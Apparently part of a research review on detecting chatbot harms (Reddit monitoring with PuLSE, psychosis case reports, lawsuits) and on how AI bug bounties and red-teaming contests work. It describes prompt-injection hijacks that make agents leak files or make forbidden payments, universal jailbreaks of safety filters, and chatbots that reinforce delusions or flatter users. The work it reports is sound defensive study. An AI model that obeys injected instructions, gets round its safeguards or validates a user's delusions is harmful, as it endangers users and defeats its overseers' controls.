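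Drop-out complicates the results further. Nearly 60% of the original participants had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but some of that difference reflects who came back. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but this helps only to the extent that the characteristics they measured explain who returned.

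A better study would survey the same people at least three times about their chatbot use, human company and well-being, and compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, but not the effect of changes in their lives, such as a new illness or a failing marriage.

### How PuLSE monitors public posts

Public posts, like the conversations that Anthropic groups with Clio, can reveal an effect that nobody thought to ask about. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. They also designed a monitoring method called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), which works as follows:

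1. A language model converts each post into an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct each embedding from a few items in a list of 64 features. Another language model reads posts in which a feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant".
3. Each day, the software checks how well the features describe new posts. If the error is reliably more than 5% above its earlier level, the network learns a new set.
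4. People choose which features to watch.
5. The software raises an alert when a feature's share of posts is reliably more than 5% above its past average (for example, above 1.05% if the average was 1%).

Deciding that a rise is real takes some care, because running an ordinary test every day leads to false alarms, just as checking many signs at once does. PuLSE uses a test based on betting instead. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets each day that the feature's share of posts will exceed a limit m, which is 1.05 times the past average. The gambler's money changes like this:

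new money = old money × (1 + λ(x − m))

Here x is that day's share and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier days. If the expected share never exceeds m, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most 10%, however long the betting goes on. PuLSE therefore raises an alert at $10 when it monitors one feature. With 64 features, it raises an alert when the money for any one of them reaches $640, which keeps the overall risk of a false alert at 10%.

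### The rise after GPT-4o

Dai and colleagues first looked for trends in hindsight, with a larger set of features. Posts about attachment to or companionship with AI grew from 0.6% of the total in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7% to 3.0% by November 2025. The researchers fitted a line to each trend and allowed it to bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. Both lines bent upwards on 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o came out, in at least half of 100 repetitions with resampled posts.

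This doesn't show that GPT-4o caused the rise, and Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. The line could bend only on a release date, so if people had begun posting more in early June, it would still have bent on 13 May, the nearest one. OpenAI had also begun to give ChatGPT a memory of past conversations that April, which may have contributed.

They then ran PuLSE on the same posts as if they were arriving day by day. These are the alerts for the features they chose to watch, in tests that began between September 2023 and April 2024:

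| Feature | Alert if watched alone | Alert if all 64 features were watched |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 20 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
| Gratitude towards ChatGPT | 25 October 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | 19 December 2024 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | 1 February 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | 8 March 2025 | 29 May 2025 |

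The October alert was thus about treating ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant, which is often separate from attachment to it. In the earlier analysis, 2,253 posts concerned therapy and 2,926 concerned companionship, but only 364 concerned both.

### How much warning PuLSE would have given

Dai and colleagues chose the therapy features by hand, knowing that emotional use of ChatGPT would become a public concern. Someone in 2024, without that knowledge, might have chosen others. No test raised an alert with the first set of features, from March 2023, because its "therapy" feature matched later posts poorly. The researchers also named their features with GPT-4.1 mini, which didn't exist until April 2025, though an earlier model could probably have named them too.

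This objection is only partly right. Someone monitoring all 64 features would have needed no foresight about therapy, and would still have received the alert four months before OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. But they would also have had to sort through alerts about harmless changes. For example, posts about error messages more than doubled as a share of the total between January 2023 and November 2025. The 10% limit covers only false alarms due to chance, not real increases that turn out not to matter or a burst of posts after a newspaper article.

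The alert would also have revealed less than the paper's abstract implies. Dai and colleagues write in the abstract that it came months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect, but their timeline includes OpenAI's August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o, which has a section on emotional reliance. Newspapers were covering AI therapy by late October 2024. PuLSE would have added evidence that the use of AI for therapy was growing.

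A rise in posts also does not show a rise in harm. In about 20% of the posts about therapy but not companionship, the writer also described ChatGPT's positive effect on their life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. To learn whether users were suffering, someone would have had to read the posts and then follow up with a survey or usage data.

### Who posts, and why

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. About half of each day's posts in the ChatGPT forum came from people who had never posted there before, so a few active members did not drive the trends. But people post about what seems new or upsetting. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of the total, which Dai and colleagues attribute partly to programming with ChatGPT becoming routine.

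People are more likely to post about changes they feel strongly about. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints in the forum over the following week involved emotional engagement. OpenAI's economists had estimated that about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and social or emotional matters. The two figures are compatible because posts are better evidence of how much a change matters to the people it affects than of how many people it affects.

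The choice of forum can introduce a much larger bias. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. About 15% of the posts they classified were mainly about addiction, dependence or damaged relationships, and another 13% were mainly about relapse or recovery. Such posts show how people experience compulsive use and what helps them stop. The percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general, because the two forums exist for these subjects.

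Researchers can also follow the same people's posts over time. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares what people wrote before and after they began using companion chatbots. Afterwards they wrote more about grief and about other people, and expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. As with the surveys, people may have sought a companion chatbot because their lives were already getting worse.

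### Case reports

In a case report, doctors describe one patient in detail, and in a case series they describe several. In 2025, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her conversations with the chatbot and found that it had encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication.

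The report suggests a mechanism that researchers can test, in which a chatbot strengthens a delusion by agreeing with it. It cannot establish that the chatbot caused this woman's psychosis, because she had also slept very little and was taking prescription stimulants. Doctors investigating a drug's side effects check whether a symptom disappears when the patient stops the drug and returns when they resume it. The woman's psychosis returned three months later, but by then she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants, and was still using chatbots heavily.

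In another case from 2025, the immediate cause was much clearer. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who arrived at hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. After reading about the harms of table salt and consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. Blood tests confirmed bromide poisoning, which can cause psychosis, and he recovered with treatment. But the doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not check what he had asked or what ChatGPT had told him.

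Doctors publish cases they find unusual, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of how often something happens. Many chatbot users will also become ill by coincidence. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, then 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would do so each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to ChatGPT about their delusions.

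Health records let researchers compare the number of cases with a known number of patients. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found a few dozen patients, fewer than one in 1,000, whose notes described possible harm, most often involving delusions. The true number could be higher, because clinicians who never ask about chatbots will seldom write about them, or lower, because the notes record only that chatbot use and symptoms occurred together.

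### Court filings

Lawsuits can reveal evidence that doctors and researchers would not normally see. Several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths. In such cases, the family may submit whole conversations, and the court can order the company to hand over internal documents. Zhu and colleagues note that courts are considering whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech or a regulated product.

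In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company's automatic moderation had flagged 377 messages in their son's ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content, and that nobody had stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true. If the parents are right about the flags, OpenAI had recorded warning signs at a time when, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was not yet searching conversations for users in distress.

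Each side in a lawsuit selects the passages that help its case, and the claims in a complaint are only allegations until a court has tested them. If the parties settle, the internal documents may never become public. Lawsuits are also an unusual sample, because they mostly follow very severe harm, and a family can sue over a chatbot only if it knows about the conversations.

### From cases to a measure of risk

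Researchers can test a suspicion raised by individual cases with a case-control study, which starts from people who have fallen ill. Suppose that hospitals question 200 patients with a first episode of psychosis and 200 similar people without one. If 60 of the patients and 30 of the others had been using a chatbot for more than an hour a day, the odds of heavy use would be 2.4 times as high among the patients:

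(60 ÷ 140) ÷ (30 ÷ 170) ≈ 2.4

This design suits rare harms because the researchers don't have to follow hundreds of thousands of healthy users until a few fall ill. The main difficulty is that psychosis often develops over months, so heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom. The researchers would have to ask patients about their chatbot use in the period before their first symptoms, and check the answers against chat histories that patients agreed to share, since their memory of those months may be unreliable.

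## How bug bounties for AI systems work

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find flaws before they hurt anyone. The practice comes from software security. Google has run a bounty since 2010, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. A company running a bounty publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. It also sets rules of conduct, such as a ban on reading other people's data, and often promises not to sue people who follow them. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately. The company's staff then triage the report by checking that the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and deciding who must act. Engineers fix the flaw, the company pays the finder, and the finder may then publish the details.

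### One report from discovery to payment

Suppose Ana, an independent researcher, notices that text on a web page can make OpenAI's browsing agent send a user's private files to a stranger. She reads the rules of the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March. The program covers cases in which an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, if the hijack works at least 50% of the time.

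Ana sets up two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. Bounties commonly require this. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, allow testers to target only their own accounts. She tries the attack 20 times, and it works 13 times (65%). Her report gives the date, the product version, the exact steps and all 20 results. She also recommends that the agent ask the user before sending files to anyone. This could raise her reward because the top payment of $7,500 is for serious, consistently reproducible flaws with clear recommended steps, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

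Ana submits the report through Bugcrowd, which hosts bounties for other companies. OpenAI's staff check whether anyone has already reported the flaw, repeat her steps and judge how much harm an attacker could do. If they decide it is an ordinary security vulnerability, they can pass it to OpenAI's security bounty, which has higher rewards. Engineers might then add a confirmation step, filter the text that reaches the agent, or train the model to ignore such instructions. They run the attack again to see how often it still works, and OpenAI pays Ana. OpenAI also publishes an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, for technical security vulnerabilities that outsiders report (OpenAI, 2025).

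### What changes with AI

A conventional program normally does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so someone checking a bug report can follow its steps and see the bug. A language model may respond differently each time. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when Google's staff fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the researcher did, or the fault appears only once in a hundred tries. They would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that rare. Closely related models can also respond differently, and a fault may vanish and return as a company adjusts its model.

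OpenAI's 50% rule means its staff don't have to look for rare faults, but they still need to test each hijack enough times to apply the rule fairly. In 10 tries, a hijack that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding in fewer than half and appearing to miss the threshold. One that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of appearing to meet it. With 100 tries, each error has less than a 3% chance of occurring.

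The rule also favours flaws that staff can easily confirm, which are not always the most dangerous. A hijack that works only 5% of the time is harder to confirm, but an attacker who used it on 100,000 agents would gain control of about 5,000.

Engineers can often repair ordinary software by editing a few lines of code, but no single line makes a language model follow a hidden instruction. Further training or a new filter may stop the reported attack but not a slightly different one, and may also make the model refuse harmless requests.

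Bounties usually reward only the first person to report a flaw. In conventional software, engineers can tell from the code whether two reports have the same cause. It is harder to decide whom to pay for jailbreaks, because two with different wording may exploit the same weakness in a model or different ones. Brown and Jaycox give this as one reason why Google left jailbreaks out of its bounty.

Many apps can run on the same company's model, so a flaw in that model can affect all of them, and the app makers may be unable to fix it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) recommend that app makers either forward reports of such flaws to the model's developer or tell researchers where to send them. Researchers can also sell flaws to 0DIN, a bounty program that covers models from several developers, including Amazon and Anthropic. It pays $500 to $1,000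 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for a way to extract a model's parameters.

Harm also depends on context. The same list of overdose symptoms might help a nurse but endanger someone in despair. Companies avoid many arguments about context by paying mainly for flaws that let an attacker hurt someone else. Google's rules of early 2025 covered hidden instructions that changed a victim's account, but not false or forbidden content in the user's own session. Google based rewards on an attack's impact and probability, from public credit if both were low to as much as $13,337 if both were high. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine.

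### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with a top reward of $20,000 and raised it to $100,000 in March 2025, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported. By March 2026 the company had paid for 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards again. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses reward well-documented reports and repeat contributors. The top base reward stayed the same, but the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, so people who find less spectacular flaws also benefit.

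The Safety Bug Bounty accepts problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Besides hijacked agents, it covers leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning and ways of evading account bans or controls on automated use. General jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned one of these into a continuing programme, the Bio Bounty. It pays $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the model's safeguards across a set challenge on biological risks.

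OpenAI's reward for a universal biology jailbreak is nearly seven times its top announced reward for hijacking an agent. A hijack can harm ordinary users today, but a biological weapon could do far more harm. A universal jailbreak probably also takes more work to find, so a company has to pay more to attract skilled people.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic was already running an invite-only bug bounty programme when it announced a new round in August 2024, with up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A later round offered up to $25,000. Axios overlooked the existing programme when it reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

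Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply, and those Anthropic accepts get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current filters. They also get a set of dangerous questions that the jailbreak should make the model answer. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anyone else can submit a universal jailbreak through an open form.

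Anthropic's public security bounty covers only the company's infrastructure and code. Anthropic provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but promises no payment for these reports. The company may close theoretical reports written by AI, which have become a burden for many bounty programs.

Google began paying for reports of AI flaws in October 2023 as part of its bounty for abuse. Brown and Jaycox write that Google received more than 140 reports in the first year and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to reduce the risk, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties.

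Google opened a separate AI bounty in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest reward, $20,000, is for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app or the AI features in Search. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher figure, which probably includes bonuses. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment problems in themselves, and asks users to report bad content through the products. But it does pay for attacks that leak data or alter an account, so it seems to judge an attack by its effect. According to heise online, Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid through all its bounties.

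Microsoft also runs a bounty that covers AI, with a separate table for judging the severity of AI flaws. It changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor Piao and colleagues studied, mainly to adjust its criteria and rewards. In 2023, Microsoft and Google were the first vendors in the study to accept reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies a company's private model.

The main programmes with published terms compare as follows:

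| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in its products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 at launch | Anyone |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Selected researchers |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Varies | Anyone |
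| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Selected researchers |
| Google, AI | Attacks that alter accounts, leak data or steal models | $20,000 before bonuses | Anyone |

The programmes also differ in how far researchers may share what they find. Someone who discovers a security flaw in Anthropic's code may report a similar one to other companies. Participants in its jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This secrecy keeps dangerous methods from spreading, but if a method also works on a competitor's model, the researcher needs Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor.

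Brown and Jaycox describe Google's approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". But researchers lose the reward if they publish a flaw before giving Google time to fix it.

### The policies of 264 vendors

Most AI companies have much less detailed rules. Piao and colleagues studied 264 vendors from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the files in which websites give their security contacts. Of the vendors, 40% offered rewards, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without paying, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel.

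The researchers divided the policies into standard parts, such as scope, rewards and legal terms, and collected 422 passages about AI. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages by theme, with strong agreement (kappa = 0.82). One of them then sorted the rest.

Piao and colleagues found that 46 vendors (17%) explained how to report AI-specific flaws, although eight of these, including OpenAI at the time, offered only an unpaid side channel. Seven vendors (3%) refused all such reports. Another 115 (44%) had a policy or contact address but did not mention AI flaws, and the remaining 96 (36%) had no reporting channel. The first two groups add up to 53 vendors whose policies mention AI flaws, but the researchers elsewhere count 48 such policies and do not explain the difference.

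A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed several such flaws although its policy doesn't mention them. The study also could not cover the rules of private bounties.

Where policies did mention AI flaws, the treatment depended on the type:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
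| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors nearly always accepted flaws that they defined by a familiar security breach, such as a leak of customer data, but were much less willing to accept flaws that they defined by the model's output. The numbers are small, so the exact shares could easily change as more vendors write rules for AI.

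Thirty-three bounties published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as they did for other flaws of equal severity, nine usually paid more, and four paid less.

The researchers tracked policy changes only until August 2025, before Google opened its separate AI bounty and OpenAI began paying for safety flaws. Both companies now pay for more kinds of AI flaw, but their public programmes still exclude most content problems.

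### The argument that the risk is inherent

To explain their exclusions, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was to be expected from a model, and five said such flaws were hard to reproduce. Google gave another reason, that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", and Piao and colleagues took their paper's title from this statement. For example, a developer can't remove a model's ability to write persuasive scams without damaging its ability to write persuasive letters.

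In its rules, however, Google uses this argument to introduce a bounty for reporting abuse risks, not to refuse payment. Google explains why the remedy is usually to limit large-scale misuse rather than switch the feature off. One of its examples is an app that shows users which of their contacts have joined. If the app doesn't limit lookups, spammers can use it to build a huge database, so a researcher could earn a reward for reporting the missing limit.

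Google gave other reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they typically affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and any model may have an infinite number of them. OpenAI's original position was closer to the argument from inherent risk. In 2023 it said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

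Piao and colleagues reply that such statements suggest companies are selling products they admit they can never fix, at least not directly. Customers have more reason to want outsiders to examine a risk if it is permanent. Companies can also reduce a risk without eliminating it. Anthropic and OpenAI can't rule out every jailbreak, but both now pay for universal jailbreaks on biology, which they can use to improve their filters. They require one method to work across a set challenge, so they avoid paying for many small variations.

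The vendors have a better argument about cost. At 0DIN's prices, 10,000 ordinary jailbreaks would cost $5 million to $10 million, and the model might have just as many left. A company can reasonably set a high threshold for payment, but that is no reason to turn away unpaid reports, which could reveal the failures that are becoming more common.

Piao and colleagues recommend separate reporting channels and monitoring of trends for content problems, rather than asking vendors to bring all of them into their bounties. They point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive messages. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The true mismatch may be smaller, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and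 journalists seldom hear about security holes that companies quietly fix.

### Paying for evidence of slow psychological harm

Emotional reliance fits the rules even less well than jailbreaks do. Suppose a psychologist has followed 30 people who talked to a chatbot every night for three months. Surveys and voluntarily shared chat histories suggest that many withdrew from their friends as the chatbot encouraged them to stay and talk.

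The psychologist could submit this to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case. But OpenAI requires "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps". The path from a warm reply to a lost friendship is indirect and depends on many decisions by the user. Fixing the problem may require changing the chatbot's whole manner, which is not a discrete step.

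Other common rules would also be obstacles. OpenAI's staff could not reproduce the harm by putting someone else through the same three months. The harm arises in the user's own session, with no attacker, and Google excludes jailbreaks partly because of that distinction. Testers who may use only their own accounts could observe the harm directly only by becoming dependent on the chatbot themselves. A bounty that pays only the first reporter also discourages later reports, although similar reports of a slow harm make coincidence less likely as they accumulate.

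A company could change these rules, but paying only for evidence of harm would distort the research. If many teams tested a harmless chatbot, a few would seem to find harm by chance, and the company would pay only those teams. A research grant pays for the work whatever the result. In 2024 Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other flaws outside its bounty, and a chatbot company could fund studies of emotional reliance in the same way.

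A bounty could more easily pay for evidence about the chatbot's side of the conversation. The company could publish a set of clinical situations and reward anyone who found that, in at least half of repeated simulated conversations, the model encouraged a delusion or urged the user to avoid friends. Staff could reproduce the failure and check whether a later version of the model still had it. The company and the researcher might still disagree about whether a reply was bad enough to earn a reward, since even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI sometimes disagreed. Researchers would also need usage data and trials to learn how often the failure occurs and what it does to people.

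## What bounties and contests have found

Bounties and public contests have revealed bias, gaps in documentation and many ways to bypass AI models' safeguards. Organisers usually publish totals and examples but keep the most dangerous methods secret.

### Bias in Twitter's image cropping

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping image previews seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Twitter tested the software, found small differences by race and gender, and began to phase it out in 2021. That August, the company ran a bounty for algorithmic bias at the hacker conference DEF CON. It released the cropping model's code and offered a top prize of $3,500 for demonstrating a harm.

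The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them until the model rated them more worth showing. The changes tended to make a face look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other prize winners found that the model tended to crop out people with white or grey hair and favoured English text over Arabic. Twitter's own study had focused on race and gender, so the contestants found kinds of bias that the company had not measured. They did not establish how many real pictures the software had cropped badly.

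### Flaws in a language model

At the 2023 DEF CON conference, 2,244 people competed for points by trying to make eight language models misbehave in individual conversations. A single bad reply is weak evidence of how often a model gives such replies, so in 2024 the organisers asked for evidence of general flaws. That year, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and earned cash if they showed that the institute needed to change the model's public documentation.

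If the documentation said that the model refuses to give instructions for fraud, for example, a participant might submit 50 requests for them and show that the model answered 20. A panel from the institute's safety programme judged the reports. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues describe the exercise in *To Err is AI* (2024) and draw lessons about how to run a reporting process, what a report should contain and how to staff the team that judges it.

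By comparing a model with its documentation, the panel avoids many arguments about whether a single reply is offensive. However, if a developer promises little in its documentation, participants have little to disprove.

### Attacks on safeguards

Anthropic has used bounties to test its safety filters. In the first test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer ten dangerous questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the filters blocked too many harmless requests to be practical.

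Anthropic then built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight levels of questions, in more than 300,000 chats. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. A later version of the filters held up better. Testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

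The largest published contest tested agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they act on a user's behalf. Zou, Lin and colleagues report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The 22 agents ran on leading companies' models in 44 simulated settings, with imaginary victims and money. Participants made 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment.

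About one attack in 30 succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 97% chance within 100. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

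Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the contest, opened another in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that participants had to attack the agents using prompt injection. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

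The number of successful attacks depends on how many attempts people make as well as how weak the system is. Suppose contestants attack one model 10,000 times and succeed in 5% of attempts, while a larger prize attracts 100,000 attacks on another model, of which 1% succeed. The second model is harder to attack, but the organisers will count 1,000 successes against it and only 500 against the first.

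Contest results also depend on the attackers' skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in the company's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. If such people drop out, the number of successful attacks will fall even if the models stay the same.

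The effort needed for a successful attack is more informative. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, contestants broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes, according to Fredrikson, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though usually no more than about a day. This measure is rough, because an expert can find more in an hour than a beginner can. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours would rule out only rates above one per 1,000 hours, and only for testers of the same skill.

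Like the results of Anthropic's attacks on its own browser agent, these figures don't measure how often people are harmed. If an agent encountered one attack in every 100,000 tasks and 3.3% of attacks succeeded, about one task in three million would end in a successful attack. To estimate the real rate, a company would need usage data on how often attackers try.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

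Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. A company can estimate the number of flaws in a system in a similar way if two groups search for them independently.

Suppose that one group finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first group found 12 of the second group's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it found 40% of all flaws too, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. In general, if the groups find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m of them, the estimated total is:

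N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Together the groups found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain undiscovered. The estimate is uncertain because both groups found only 12 of the same flaws. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both groups tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose that there are really 200 flaws, 40 easy and 160 hard:

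| | Easy flaws (40) | Hard flaws (160) | Total (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the first group | 24 (60%) | 16 (10%) | 40 |
| Found by the second group | 18 (45%) | 12 (7.5%) | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The groups would report the same 40, 30 and 12 as before, and the company would conclude that 42 flaws remained when the true number was 142.

Searchers who use the same AI tools make this problem worse, because they tend to find the same things. A company could reduce the bias by comparing groups that work differently, such as an automated scanner and a team of psychologists. But if the groups look for completely different kinds of flaw, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The company also has to recognise when two reports describe the same flaw. If it matched only 8 of the 12 shared flaws in the first example, it would estimate a total of 150.

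### A bounty that repairs the model

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a bounty in which software judges each submission and uses the accepted ones to improve the model. Imagine a bank with a model, f, that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. A participant submits a group, g, such as self-employed people under 30, and a model, h, that is supposed to make better predictions for that group. The software tests both models on data that the participant has not seen, and accepts the submission if:

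P(g) × [error of f in g − error of h in g] ≥ ε

P(g) is the group's share of all applicants, and ε is a threshold that the bank sets in advance. After accepting a submission, the bank uses h for people in the group and f for everyone else.

If the group makes up 10% of applicants and the new model cuts the group's error rate from 30% to 10%, the total error falls by 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points, for example from 15% to 13%. If ε is one point, the software accepts the submission.

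Every accepted submission lowers the total error by at least a threshold, ε, and the error can't fall below zero. A bank that starts with an error of 15% and a threshold of one percentage point can therefore accept at most 15 submissions, which also limits its payouts. Participants may propose any group, so the bank doesn't have to guess in advance who is badly served.

Groups can overlap, so a new model that helps women on average might do worse for self-employed women under 30, whom an earlier submission had helped. The algorithm checks for this and, if the loss is large enough, returns that group to the earlier model. These repairs also lower the total error, so the process still ends.

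The threshold puts small groups at a disadvantage. If a group makes up 0.5% of applicants, a perfect model for that group can lower the total error by at most half a percentage point. With a threshold of one point, the bank would reject that model even if its current model were wrong about every member of the group. The bank could lower the threshold, but it would then need more test data to tell real improvements from luck, especially after many people had tried many models.

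The algorithm also needs correct answers to compare with the predictions. The bank gets these eventually, when it learns who repaid a loan. A chatbot company has no record of the right reply to a lonely user, so it could use this method only after experts agree on which replies are good.

### Paying testers for novelty

When many people attack a model at once, they tend to try the same obvious things. In a chapter of *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, Walter (2026), with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet, tested whether paying people would lead them to try less obvious attacks. They recruited 1,075 people online for two experiments. Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text.

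Software scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1. The comparison group's bonus depended only on this score. For the other participants, the researchers multiplied the harassment score by a novelty score, which measured how far the reply's embedding was from that of the most similar reply anyone in their group had already obtained in another chat. A reply scoring 0.8 for harassment and 0.3 for novelty would count for less (0.24) than a milder but more original reply scoring 0.5 and 0.6 (0.30).

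Multiplying the bonus by a novelty score below 1 reduces it, which might make people try less hard. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore used novelty scores from 1 to 2, so that the same reply earned at least as much as in the comparison group.

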